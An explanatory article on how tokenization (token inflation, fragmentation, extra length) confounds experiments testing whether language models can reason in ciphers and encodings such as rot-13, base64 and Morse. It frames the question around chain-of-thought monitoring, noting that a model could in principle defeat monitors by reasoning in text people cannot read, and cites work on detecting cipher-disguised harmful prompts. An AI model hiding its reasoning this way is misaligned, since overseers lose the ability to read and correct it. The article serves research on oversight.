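# How tokenization confounds tests of language-model reasoning in ciphers and encodings

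## What does it mean to say that a model cannot reason in a cipher?

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A cipher keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its tokens, usually into more numerous and less common ones. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in a cipher, it may be unable to do the reasoning in the cipher, or it may have trouble with the spelling, the extra length or the unfamiliar code. A tokenization confound occurs when researchers mistake an effect of how text is split into tokens for an effect of the reasoning they are testing.

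### Tokens, prediction and chain of thought

Before a model receives any text, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. One common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in *Speech and Language Processing* with a toy text of ten letters, A B D C A B E C A B. The procedure starts with single characters and finds the most common adjacent pair. Here that pair is A B, so AB becomes a new token and the text shrinks from ten tokens to seven. The most common pair is now C followed by AB, and merging those into CAB leaves five tokens.

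Real tokenizers are built from tens of thousands of such merges on a very large body of text, and have vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words become single tokens, while a rare string is split into several short ones, or in the worst case into single letters. The merges then stay fixed, so a string that was rare in the tokenizer's training text will be split however often a researcher repeats it in a test. Small changes in spelling can also change the split. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer uses one token for "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence but two, "Any" and "how", at the start of one.

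Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the text "So long and thanks for" might be followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with 0.33. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's output becomes part of its next input.

Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, such as "three boxes of 17 make 51, plus 4 makes 55", and it uses this loop. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes chain of thought as a form of working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. A long enough series of dependent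 steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, although a short one can take place entirely inside the network.

### Kinds of cipher

For experiments on language models, a broad definition of "cipher" is more useful than the narrow one cryptographers use. It covers any reversible rewriting of text, including standard encodings that anyone who knows them can decode.

A letter substitution replaces each letter with another and keeps the order. Rot-13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and turns "the answer is seven" into "gur nafjre vf frira". The spaces stay in place and repeated letters still repeat, so the two e's in "seven" become two r's. A transposition keeps the letters and changes their order. Writing each word backwards, for example, turns the same sentence into "eht rewsna si neves".

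Re-encoding replaces the characters with symbols from another system. In Morse code, "seven" is "... . ...- . -.", with one group of dots and dashes for each letter. In base64, a scheme for carrying computer data as plain text, it is "c2V2ZW4=". Base64 is awkward to do by hand because it mixes neighbouring letters. *Base64Bench*, a small test of how well models encode and decode base64, explains that the scheme joins the letters' eight-bit codes and then cuts the result into six-bit chunks. In "seven", the bits of the first e end up in the characters "2V" and those of the second e in "ZW". A letter-by-letter table is therefore not enough for base64, as it is for rot-13 or Morse.

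These ciphers keep all the information in the sentence, except that Morse code loses capitalization. Anyone with the key could recover every word, so missing information cannot explain a drop in a model's score.

### Reading, writing and reasoning

"Working in a cipher" can refer to three different tasks. Suppose the problem is "Ann has three apples and buys four more. How many does she have now?"

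In a reading test, the question is in rot-13 and everything else is in English. The model may first decode the question and then solve it as an ordinary English problem. A right answer therefore shows that the model can decode rot-13, but not whether it could have worked out the answer in rot-13.

In a writing test, the question and the working are in English and only the answer, "frira", has to be in the cipher. The model finishes reasoning before it writes any ciphered letters. Scoring can mislead here because the usual rule, exact matching, accepts only the expected string. A model that adds correctly but gets one letter of "frira" wrong scores the same as a model that cannot add. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found exact matching in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks (standardised tests of language models) that they reviewed.

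In a reasoning test, the question and answer may be in plain English, but the steps in between must be in the cipher. The model has to work out each step, spell it in rot-13, and then base the next step on its own ciphered words. If it misspells a number, the error stays in the text and can affect every later step.

A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the others. A translation test combines reading and writing, but it gives the model a finished sentence, so the model never has to compose a thought and encipher it at the same time. A model may also know a rule but fail to follow it while reasoning. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking a style rule, such as a requirement to use only lowercase letters, and then continued to break it.

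A correct answer after a page of rot-13 does not prove that the model reasoned in rot-13. A model can add three and four without writing anything down, and on a task that easy, the ciphered steps may contribute nothing to the answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. Only tasks of the first kind can show whether a model can reason in ciphered text, and a researcher can identify them by checking that the model fails when it has to answer immediately.

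### The claim at issue

Researchers have reported that models can lose accuracy when they reason in ciphers they can translate. This finding matters because people who oversee models by reading their reasoning want to know whether a model could reason in text that people cannot read.

Developers now typically have one advanced AI system review both the actions of another and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle defeat most monitoring by using tokens with meanings that people can't decode. They think current models don't do this, because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words the way people do. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes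 that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Evidence that models reason badly in ciphers would be somewhat reassuring, provided that the cause will last.

The claim that a model "cannot reason in a cipher" can be about performance or competence, and whether it will last depends on which is meant. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, take this distinction from cognitive science. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. As a claim about performance, "the model cannot reason in rot-13" means that this model, with this tokenizer and this much practice, scores worse when it has to write its working in rot-13. That may be all an overseer needs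 to know about a model in use today, since a model that cannot spell in a cipher will not be able to plan much in it. As a claim about competence, it means that the model's reasoning depends on ordinary language and would break down in the cipher even if the model could spell in it without difficulty.

The two statements lead to different predictions. If spelling is the obstacle, a different tokenizer or more practice with the cipher might remove it, and we would lose that reassurance. A dependence on ordinary language could be harder to train away. A drop in scores establishes only the statement about performance.

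### Rival explanations of a failure

At least six things could cause the drop, and several could be at work at once.

- Fragmentation: the cipher breaks a familiar word into more and smaller tokens, and the model handles the pieces less well than it handles the word. This happens outside ciphers too. A tokenizer built mostly on English can split the Spanish word "hondo" (deep) into "h" and "ondo", and Jurafsky and Martin warn that such splitting can lead to poor representations of meaning.
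- Length: the same sentence takes up more tokens, so the model has a longer text to keep track of and more places to slip.
- Changed computation: a transformer runs each token through its whole stack of layers. A word in five pieces gets five passes where the intact word got one, and its meaning has to come together across five positions. It is not obvious in advance whether that helps or hurts.
- An unfamiliar code: people use rot-13 and base64 on the internet, so training text contains examples of both, but it contains none of an alphabet that a researcher scrambled last week. Lack of practice could lower scores however the tokenizer happens to split the text.
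- Training or output budgets: researchers often limit how many tokens a model may write, or how many it trains on. If a cipher doubles the token count, a limit that just fits an English solution cuts the ciphered one off halfway, and a fixed amount of training covers half as many worked problems.
- A real limit on reasoning: the model reads and spells the cipher well, has enough room and practice, and still cannot carry out the steps in it.

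The budget explanation is easy to underrate because a solution cut off by the token limit is scored like any other wrong answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which a larger allowance of "thinking" tokens raised a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. Failure with a small allowance is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. No score directly shows a real limit on reasoning, so researchers can argue for one only by showing that the other five explanations are unlikely.

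### Confounds and controls

A confound is a second difference between two test conditions that could produce the result on its own. A comparison of reasoning in English and in rot-13 is meant to change only whether the text is in ordinary language, but it also changes the text's tokens, length and familiarity. *Measuring what Matters* is about construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a test is supposed to measure. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) identifies internal validity as a precondition for construct validity. Internal validity requires that researchers can trace a result to the factor they are studying without interference from confounds.

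There is good evidence that side demands of this sort affect test scores. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgments of grammar. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. None of the tests involved ciphers, but the results suggest particular caution about cipher experiments on small models, where an added spelling task could be expected to lower scores the most.

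A control is an extra comparison that deals with one suspected confound. It can hold the confound constant, as a token-level cipher does by swapping whole tokens for other tokens, which makes the text unreadable but keeps the token count the same. It can also vary only the confound, as when a researcher leaves a sentence in plain English but splits it into unusual tokens. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the side task by itself and allowing retries where a strict format might cause failures. For ciphers, their advice would mean asking the model to convert a finished solution into rot-13 and counting the errors before asking it to solve a problem in rot-13.

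Researchers have disagreed about whether failing at puzzles in a scrambled alphabet shows that a model cannot reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The last letter moves two places on, which gives MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then tried a version with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, add that people also have to keep count, but that this may not hold them back, especially when they can look at the scrambled alphabet as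 they work. The drop in scores is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing them requires a further test that removes the counting but keeps the analogy.

But with enough ingenuity, someone could excuse any failure by blaming a side demand. Millière and Rathkopf allow this excuse only if the demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Spelling in rot-13 is plainly independent of arithmetic, but less clearly independent of reasoning in rot-13, because keeping usable notes in the cipher is arguably part of what "reasoning in rot-13" means.

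## How does a cipher change the tokens that a model receives?

Most ciphers used to test language models increase the number of tokens. A simple letter substitution slightly more than doubles the count, and Morse code multiplies it by about seven. Ciphers also differ in the kind of tokens they produce, because some always spell a word the same way while others change its spelling depending on where it appears in the text.

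### Merging a word and its cipher

Byte-pair encoding began as a data-compression method that replaced the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to help translation systems handle rare words. Their version merges characters instead of bytes, and only within words. Training produces an ordered list of merges. To split a new word, the program breaks it into single characters and then applies the merges in the order it learned them.

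"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" gives a toy example in which a program learns merges from four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The pair "r" and "·" occurs twice, in "newer" and "wider", as does the pair "l" and "o", in "low" and "lowest". Several pairs tie at two, so the order among them is arbitrary. The program learns four merges, which it can use to split a word that was not in its training data, such as "lower". In rot-13, "lower" is "ybjre".

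| Merge, in order | "lower" | "ybjre" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l o w e r · | y b j r e · |
| 1. r and · | l o w e r· | y b j r e · |
| 2. l and o | lo w e r· | y b j r e · |
| 3. lo and w | low e r· | y b j r e · |
| 4. e and r· | low er· | y b j r e · |

The plain word ends up as two pieces, "low" and "er·". The ciphered word keeps all six symbols because none of the merges applies to it. It contains an "r" next to an "e", but in the wrong order.

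The word "ybjre" is inherently no harder to compress than "lower", because each letter pair in rot-13 text is exactly as frequent as the pair it replaces. A tokenizer trained on the rot-13 versions of the same four words could have merged "e" with "·", "y" with "b", "yb" with "j" and "r" with "e·", and it would then split "ybjre" into "ybj" and "re·". The fragmentation therefore comes from a mismatch between the text and a list of merges that was fixed before the test began.

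Current tokenizers start from bytes, whereas the toy tokenizer starts from characters (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, *Broken Tokens?*, 2025). An English letter is one byte, so the difference is small for English, but starting from bytes lets a tokenizer split any text, including a cipher invented after it was trained. Tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer software, *tiktoken 0.9.0*, average about four bytes each.

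Real merge lists are also thousands of times longer than the toy list, so some merges will match parts of a ciphered word by chance. A real list is likely to include a merge that joins "r" and "e", since the pair is common in English. But the model learned the piece "re" from words such as "return" and "here", which are unrelated to "lower".

Unlike the parts of many rare words, the fragments of a ciphered word don't help a model work out its meaning until the model has decoded them. Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare words in their German training text and found 56 compounds, 21 names, and a few loanwords and words with familiar endings. A translator could work out most of them from their parts, as with "Sonnensystem" (solar system), from "Sonne" (sun) and "System".

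### Cuts that come before the merges

Many tokenizers first split the text by a fixed pattern, then form tokens by merging only within those pieces. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent Rust version of OpenAI's tokenizer software, lists the patterns for several model families. In cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4, a run of letters and the space before it form one piece. Digits form groups of up to three, and a run of punctuation forms its own piece.

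This pattern does little in ordinary prose except separate the words, but in a cipher that mixes letters, digits and punctuation, it sets a minimum number of tokens that no merge can reduce. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of how to prepare software packages for scanning by language models, notes that "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter "_0x50e6" takes six. The cl100k_base pattern alone would split the second string into those six: "_", "0", "x", "50", "e" and "6".

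An unfamiliar string made only of letters can still contain sequences that the tokenizer keeps whole. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The invented name takes three tokens, one of which is the real word "token". A letter-substitution cipher removes even these familiar sequences, except for any that appear in the ciphertext by chance.

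### Words that keep one spelling and words that do not

Rot-13 and other substitutions with a single fixed alphabet leave spaces unchanged, so each English word becomes one ciphered word. Zheng and colleagues point out that a byte-pair tokenizer always splits the same word between spaces into the same tokens. As a separate lowercase word in the middle of a sentence, "seven" always becomes "frira" in rot-13, with the same tokens in the same order. With enough practice, a model could learn that sequence much as it learns a foreign word.

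Several other ciphers lack this regularity. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested language models on nine ciphers, including the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating keyword. The paper's keyword, SECRETKEY, has nine letters, so the same English word can be spelled in up to nine ways, depending on which position in the keyword lines up with the word's first letter.

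They also used a rail-fence cipher, a transposition that writes the text in a zigzag over three rows and then reads off one row at a time. The ciphertext therefore begins with every fourth character of the original. For "Research shows that exercise can", it begins "Ra whec". The spaces move with the letters, so a space in the ciphertext no longer marks the end of a word.

Morse code and Bacon's cipher both replace one letter with several symbols, but a tokenizer splits them differently. Morse puts a space after each letter's group of dots and dashes. Under the cl100k_base pattern, each group is a separate piece, so "seven" takes at least five tokens, and no token contains parts of two letters. Bacon's cipher writes every letter as five symbols, each an A or a B, and the sample from Maskey and colleagues runs them together without spaces, beginning "ABBABBAABAAB". The pattern keeps such a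 string as one piece, and the merges within it don't have to stop after every fifth symbol, so a token can contain the end of one letter's code and the beginning of the next.

Base64 is also irregular, but because its six-bit chunks do not line up with the letters' eight-bit codes. In the standard (Josefsson, 2006, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*), the encoder turns each group of three bytes into four characters. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, the encoder adds zeros and marks the gap with one or two equals signs.

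The spelling of a word therefore depends on where it starts. Take "cat" in three positions:

| Text | Base64 | Where "cat" starts within a group of three bytes |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Y2F0 | First byte |
| " cat" | IGNhdA== | Second byte |
| "a cat" | YSBjYXQ= | Third byte |

In Base64, adding a space before "cat" changes every character of the word's encoding, from "Y2F0" to "IGNhdA==". The encoding of "the cat" is "dGhlIGNhdA==", which ends with the encoding of " cat" because "the" fills exactly one group of three bytes. A word can start at any of the three positions in a group. When it starts or ends partway through a group, the characters at the edges of its encoding also contain bits from the neighbouring text, so a word can have more than three encodings in running text.

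The initial cuts make the tokens more irregular. The cl100k_base pattern separates letters from digits, so "Y2F0" always becomes four tokens of one character each. It cuts "IGNhdA==" into "IGNhdA" and "==", and merges may then join some of the six letters into longer tokens. GPT-4o's pattern also cuts where a capital follows a lowercase letter, which divides "YSBjYXQ=" into "YSBj", "YXQ" and "=" before merging. A model that learned one of these sequences for "cat" would still have to learn the others.

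### Measured token inflation

Maskey and colleagues applied all nine ciphers to the same 501 English texts and counted the tokens with cl100k_base. They included two modern encryption methods, AES and RSA, for comparison with the older ciphers.

| Cipher | What it does to the text | Average tokens | Token inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain English | 95.86 | 1.00 |
| Playfair | Replaces letters in pairs | 218.04 | 2.27 |
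| Rail fence | Reorders the characters | 218.64 | 2.28 |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by a changing amount | 230.97 | 2.41 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z | 233.97 | 2.44 |
| Caesar | Shifts every letter by three | 237.72 | 2.48 |
| AES | Encrypts blocks of data | 457.08 | 4.77 |
| Morse | Writes letters as dots and dashes | 661.39 | 6.90 |
| Bacon | Writes each letter as five symbols | 760.36 | 7.93 |
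| RSA | Turns each character into a number | 1309.00 | 13.66 |

The first five ciphers work in quite different ways, but their ratios all lie between 2.27 and 2.48. They all produce about as many letters as the original had, in an order that English rarely uses. The tokenizer can therefore apply only short merges that happen to match the scrambled text.

The figure for RSA comes almost entirely from how the tokenizer handles digits. With the small key in this test, each character of the original became a number below 3233, usually with four digits. The cl100k_base pattern splits a four-digit number into a group of three digits and a single digit, and the space between numbers takes another token, so each character usually becomes three tokens. OpenAI gives an average of about four characters per token for English, which implies a ratio of around 12, not far from the 13.66 that Maskey and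 colleagues measured. Bacon's cipher writes more symbols per letter than RSA but uses fewer tokens, presumably because merges can join short runs of A and B.

### What one ratio hides

Caesar and Vigenère have almost the same token inflation, at 2.48 and 2.41, but the models in the same study could often read Caesar and almost never Vigenère. Because inflation is an average over whole texts, it does not measure whether the same word always produces the same tokens, which is true in Caesar but not in Vigenère.

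A sentence's length in tokens does not show how rare those tokens are. Two ciphered sentences can have the same number of tokens while one consists of fragments common in English and the other of fragments that the model has rarely seen. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured rarity in worked solutions to several kinds of puzzle using cross-entropy, which is higher when a model assigns the next token a lower probability. Solutions to the cipher puzzles and to cryptarithms (sums with symbols in place of digits) averaged 5.9 to 6.3 per token, against 2.1 to 3.2 for simpler tasks that involved looking up or fitting a rule. Yet accuracy on the cipher puzzles was about 99%. The hard-to-predict tokens in those puzzles were mostly unusual words that belonged in the answers, so this result does not show that rare fragments are harmless. It does show that rare tokens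 do not always lead to failure, and that researchers have to measure rarity separately from length.

Ciphers and encodings also differ in how their tokens line up with the units that a task requires. To decode rot-13, a model has to replace one letter at a time, but a token of ciphertext may hold one, two or three letters, depending on which merges applied. The model must identify the letters in each token before it can replace them. Morse takes nearly three times as many tokens as Caesar, but its tokens don't cross letter boundaries, so it could be easier to decode letter by letter.

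Arithmetic offers some evidence that token alignment affects accuracy. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7", whereas a person would group it as 1, 234 and 567. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, where the two groupings agree. Token count alone can't explain the effect, since seven-digit and nine-digit numbers both take three tokens.

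The ratio also depends on the plain text. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) counted tokens for English words with ten tokenizers. Words drawn at random from a large dictionary averaged between two and three tokens each (0.35 to 0.45 words per token), while the most common words took little more than one. A passage full of rare technical terms is therefore already split into many tokens, so rot-13 should increase its token count by a smaller factor than that of a children's story, even though the two ciphertexts might have nearly the same number of tokens per character.

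### Tokenizers of 2025 and 2026

Tokenizers newer than GPT-4's also fragment ciphers. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) enciphered a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech with a Caesar shift of three. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 128 tokens for the original and 294 for the ciphertext, or 2.3 times as many. The average token length fell from 4.8 characters to 2.1. According to Roberts and colleagues, GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so these counts apply to it too.

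Zychlinski and Kainan wanted to detect harmful requests disguised in a cipher, using little computation. They took about 20,000 English prompts and rewrote each in five ways: a Caesar shift, base64, binary, reversed text and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. Then they computed the average number of characters per token with the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. A single cut-off for each tokenizer, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, distinguished the rewritten prompts from the originals with an accuracy of at least 99.1%. Vocabulary size made little difference to the cut-off, which was 2.81 for Gemma 3, with about 262,000 tokens, and 2.71 for Llama 3.2, with about 128,000.

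The method worked much less well when Zychlinski and Kainan added Chinese and Arabic, which also have few characters per token. Models can read Chinese fluently, so a low number of characters per token doesn't prove that a text is unfamiliar to the model.

Even a partly enciphered text can lose its usual tokens. Roberts and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in an English essay one after another. The average number of characters per token fell exponentially, so the first replacements shortened the tokens most. One wrong letter in the middle of a common word is enough to block the merges that would have joined its letters. This explains why leetspeak, which leaves most consonants unchanged, was as easy to detect as base64.

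Exact token counts vary a good deal between tokenizers. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens with Grok's tokenizer, six with GPT-5's and nine with that of the early Llama models. Across larger samples, Roberts and colleagues found that the number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by roughly 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for digits and emoji. Token counts should therefore vary most for ciphers that produce digits, such as the RSA scheme above. For example, Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so a four-digit number takes four tokens, compared with two with GPT-4's.

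Even models from the same company can use different tokenizers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, it said that the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The programmer Simon Willison measured a factor of 1.46 on the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. A change like this can alter token inflation even if the cipher stays the same. If a new tokenizer used 1.35 times as many tokens for plain English but as many as before for a Caesar cipher, the ratio of 2.48 would fall to 1.84.

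## How does a longer token sequence change the computation spent on each word?

If a cipher splits a text into 2.48 times as many tokens, a model spends about 2.48 times as much computation on the same words. The extra computation could improve accuracy, because some models answer more accurately when they have extra tokens to compute over, even meaningless ones. The longer sequence could also reduce accuracy, because each token holds less of the message, related facts are further apart, and the model has more chances to make a mistake. A researcher therefore can't tell from the token count alone whether the extra length will raise or lower a score.

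### Operations per token

A model's parameters are mostly weights, which are numbers learned in training. For each token, the network multiplies nearly every weight by a value computed from the text and adds the result to a running sum. These two operations per weight add up to roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) counts the operations in a model's output layer the same way. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N is the number used. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token.

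A model that uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token performs 16 billion operations per token, or 1.6 trillion for a text of 100 tokens. Maskey and colleagues measured a 2.48-fold increase in the number of tokens under a Caesar shift. At that rate, the shifted text has 248 tokens and requires about 4.0 trillion operations.

Attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier tokens, adds computation that grows faster than the length of the text. Each token attends to itself and to every token before it, so a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 attended pairs. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs, and one of 248 tokens has 30,876, about six times as many. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *PARTREP* that doubling a prompt quadruples its attention computation for the same reason.

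In a short text, the extra pairs add little to the total computation. An 8-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers and represent each token by 4,096 numbers. Each pair then takes about half a million operations, and all 30,876 pairs take about 16 billion, or 0.4% of the 4.0 trillion total. But the model has to find the useful connections among six times as many pairs.

### Extra tokens in reading and in writing

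Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, 32 in the example above. When the model reads a ciphered question, it processes all the tokens in parallel. The extra tokens give it more positions at which to compute, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still 32 layers.

When a model writes text rather than reads it, each pass can build on the token just written. A 32-layer model that writes 248 tokens instead of 100 therefore goes through 7,936 layers in sequence instead of 3,200.

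How much those extra steps help depends on what the model does with them. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person who works at a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word, so anything needed later has to be written there. In a Caesar cipher, where tokens average about two characters, the person could add only a couple of letters at a time. There would be more intervals, but the person would spend many of them finishing the spelling of a word already chosen.

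A model could in principle use those intervals to work on the next step while spelling the current word, because, as Levy and colleagues stress, it can do much more in a pass than appears in the token it writes. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding meaningless symbols such as dots, called pause tokens, lets a class of transformers with a fixed number of layers compute functions they otherwise couldn't. In the paper's experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s when they had pause tokens, and apparently couldn't learn it without them. The proof concerns what a transformer can compute in principle, but a model trained on ordinary text may never have learned to use the fragments of a ciphered word in this way.

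### Less content in each token

The ciphered text gets more computation than the original but contains no more information. *The Script Tax* (2026) compared two ways of writing the same content, one of which tokenizers split into more tokens. The two multilingual models in the study predicted that version less well per character. Their bits per character, where lower is better, rose from 8.06 to 9.65 for mBERT and from 12.19 to 17.94 for XLM-R. The same version could look easier to predict per token, but only because each token was a smaller unit to guess.

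A model also has to rebuild each word from its fragments, a process called word recovery, before it can use the word's meaning. If that took ten of a model's 32 layers, only 22 would remain for the problem. Distances also grow, so two facts that are 40 tokens apart in English are about 100 tokens apart in a Caesar cipher.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model writes each token correctly with probability p, and errors are independent. The probability that a text of n tokens contains no error is then pⁿ. The table starts from a text of 100 plain tokens and applies the token inflation that Maskey and colleagues measured.

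| Text | Tokens | Chance of no error at 99.9% accuracy per token | Accuracy per token needed for a chance of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100 | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| Caesar | 248 | 0.78 | 99.96% |
| Bacon | 793 | 0.45 | 99.987% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to get ln(s)/ln(p), the length at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance of an error-free text falls to one half after about 693 tokens. In a Caesar cipher, 693 tokens hold only as much text as 279 tokens of plain English, and in Bacon's cipher they hold only as much as 87.

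This calculation assumes the same accuracy per token in every condition, which may be wrong. A two-letter token could be easier to get right than a whole word. If the model instead made one error per thousand letters, a Caesar text would contain as many errors as the English original, because both have the same number of letters.

Real errors are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

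To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, it did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length contributed too. Both effects would make a long ciphered solution less reliable than the formula predicts. But models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The researchers chose short words and two-digit numbers to minimize tokenization errors, whereas a cipher adds such errors at every step.

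The formula may be too pessimistic. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a synthesis of earlier studies, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens involve a real decision, and that errors are rare in the rest because they follow from grammar and the preceding text. They propose separate error rates for the two groups.

As a made-up example, suppose 9 of the 100 plain tokens are decisions, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 91 have an error rate of 0.01%. The chance of an error-free text is then 0.91. If a Caesar cipher adds 148 tokens that only complete the spelling of words already chosen, the chance falls slightly, to 0.89. But if the language model is bad at spelling in the cipher and gets 0.1% of the non-decision tokens wrong, the chance falls to 0.72. Under these assumptions, the damage from extra length depends mostly on how well the language model spells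 in the cipher.

Maskey and colleagues provide some direct evidence from ciphers. They compared how well models decrypted texts of up to 100 characters and texts of about 300. The share of exactly correct answers was lower for the longer texts by 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for GPT-4o mini. Measures that give credit for partly correct text fell by less than 0.10 for nearly all the models. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, because one wrong letter spoils an exact match but leaves most of the text intact.

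An error in the working doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a model can notice and correct it. Models can also follow long chains of simple steps without failing. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules in which each rule points to the next, and most models stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps.

### Longer inputs at the same difficulty

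Longer answers are often less accurate, but that alone doesn't show that length causes errors. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among answers of middling length and fell to 44.4% among the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% among its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. Hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong, so a fair test has to change the length while keeping the problem the same.

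Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used mathematics, general-knowledge and programming problems, and a task of adding up a few variables. In each problem, they put irrelevant text between the information needed and the question. They separately asked the models to recite the information, to check that they could still find it. With essays padding the input to a total of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without padding.

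The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues also tried padding the problems with blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, accuracy still fell on every task for both Llama and Mistral 7B. In the strictest version, they masked the padding so that no token could attend to it. The model then had the same text available as in the short problem, but with a larger gap in position numbers. Accuracy fell by 1.7 to 11.3 percentage points with 3,750 masked tokens and by 7.9 to 50 points with 30,000, depending on the model and task.

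These results show that distance by itself can lower accuracy, at least in two fairly small models. Larger commercial models were generally less affected, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summed the variables perfectly at every length when the padding was blank. The distances tested were also much greater than those in most cipher tests. To add 3,750 tokens, a plain text would need to be about 2,500 tokens long with a Caesar cipher, or about 540 with Bacon's cipher. The effect is therefore more likely to matter for a long document or chain of thought than for a question of 100 tokens.

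Much smaller additions can have an indirect effect by changing how much a model writes. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text before a problem could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning by 18%, and longer additions could shorten it by 50%. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. If a ciphered question had the same effect, a model might lose accuracy because it reasoned less, even if it decoded the question correctly.

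### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Other experiments add tokens after the question and make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, so any gain must come from the extra tokens. Early models didn't benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler, such as a row of dots, than without it, though it also showed that filler could match chain of thought on certain tasks.

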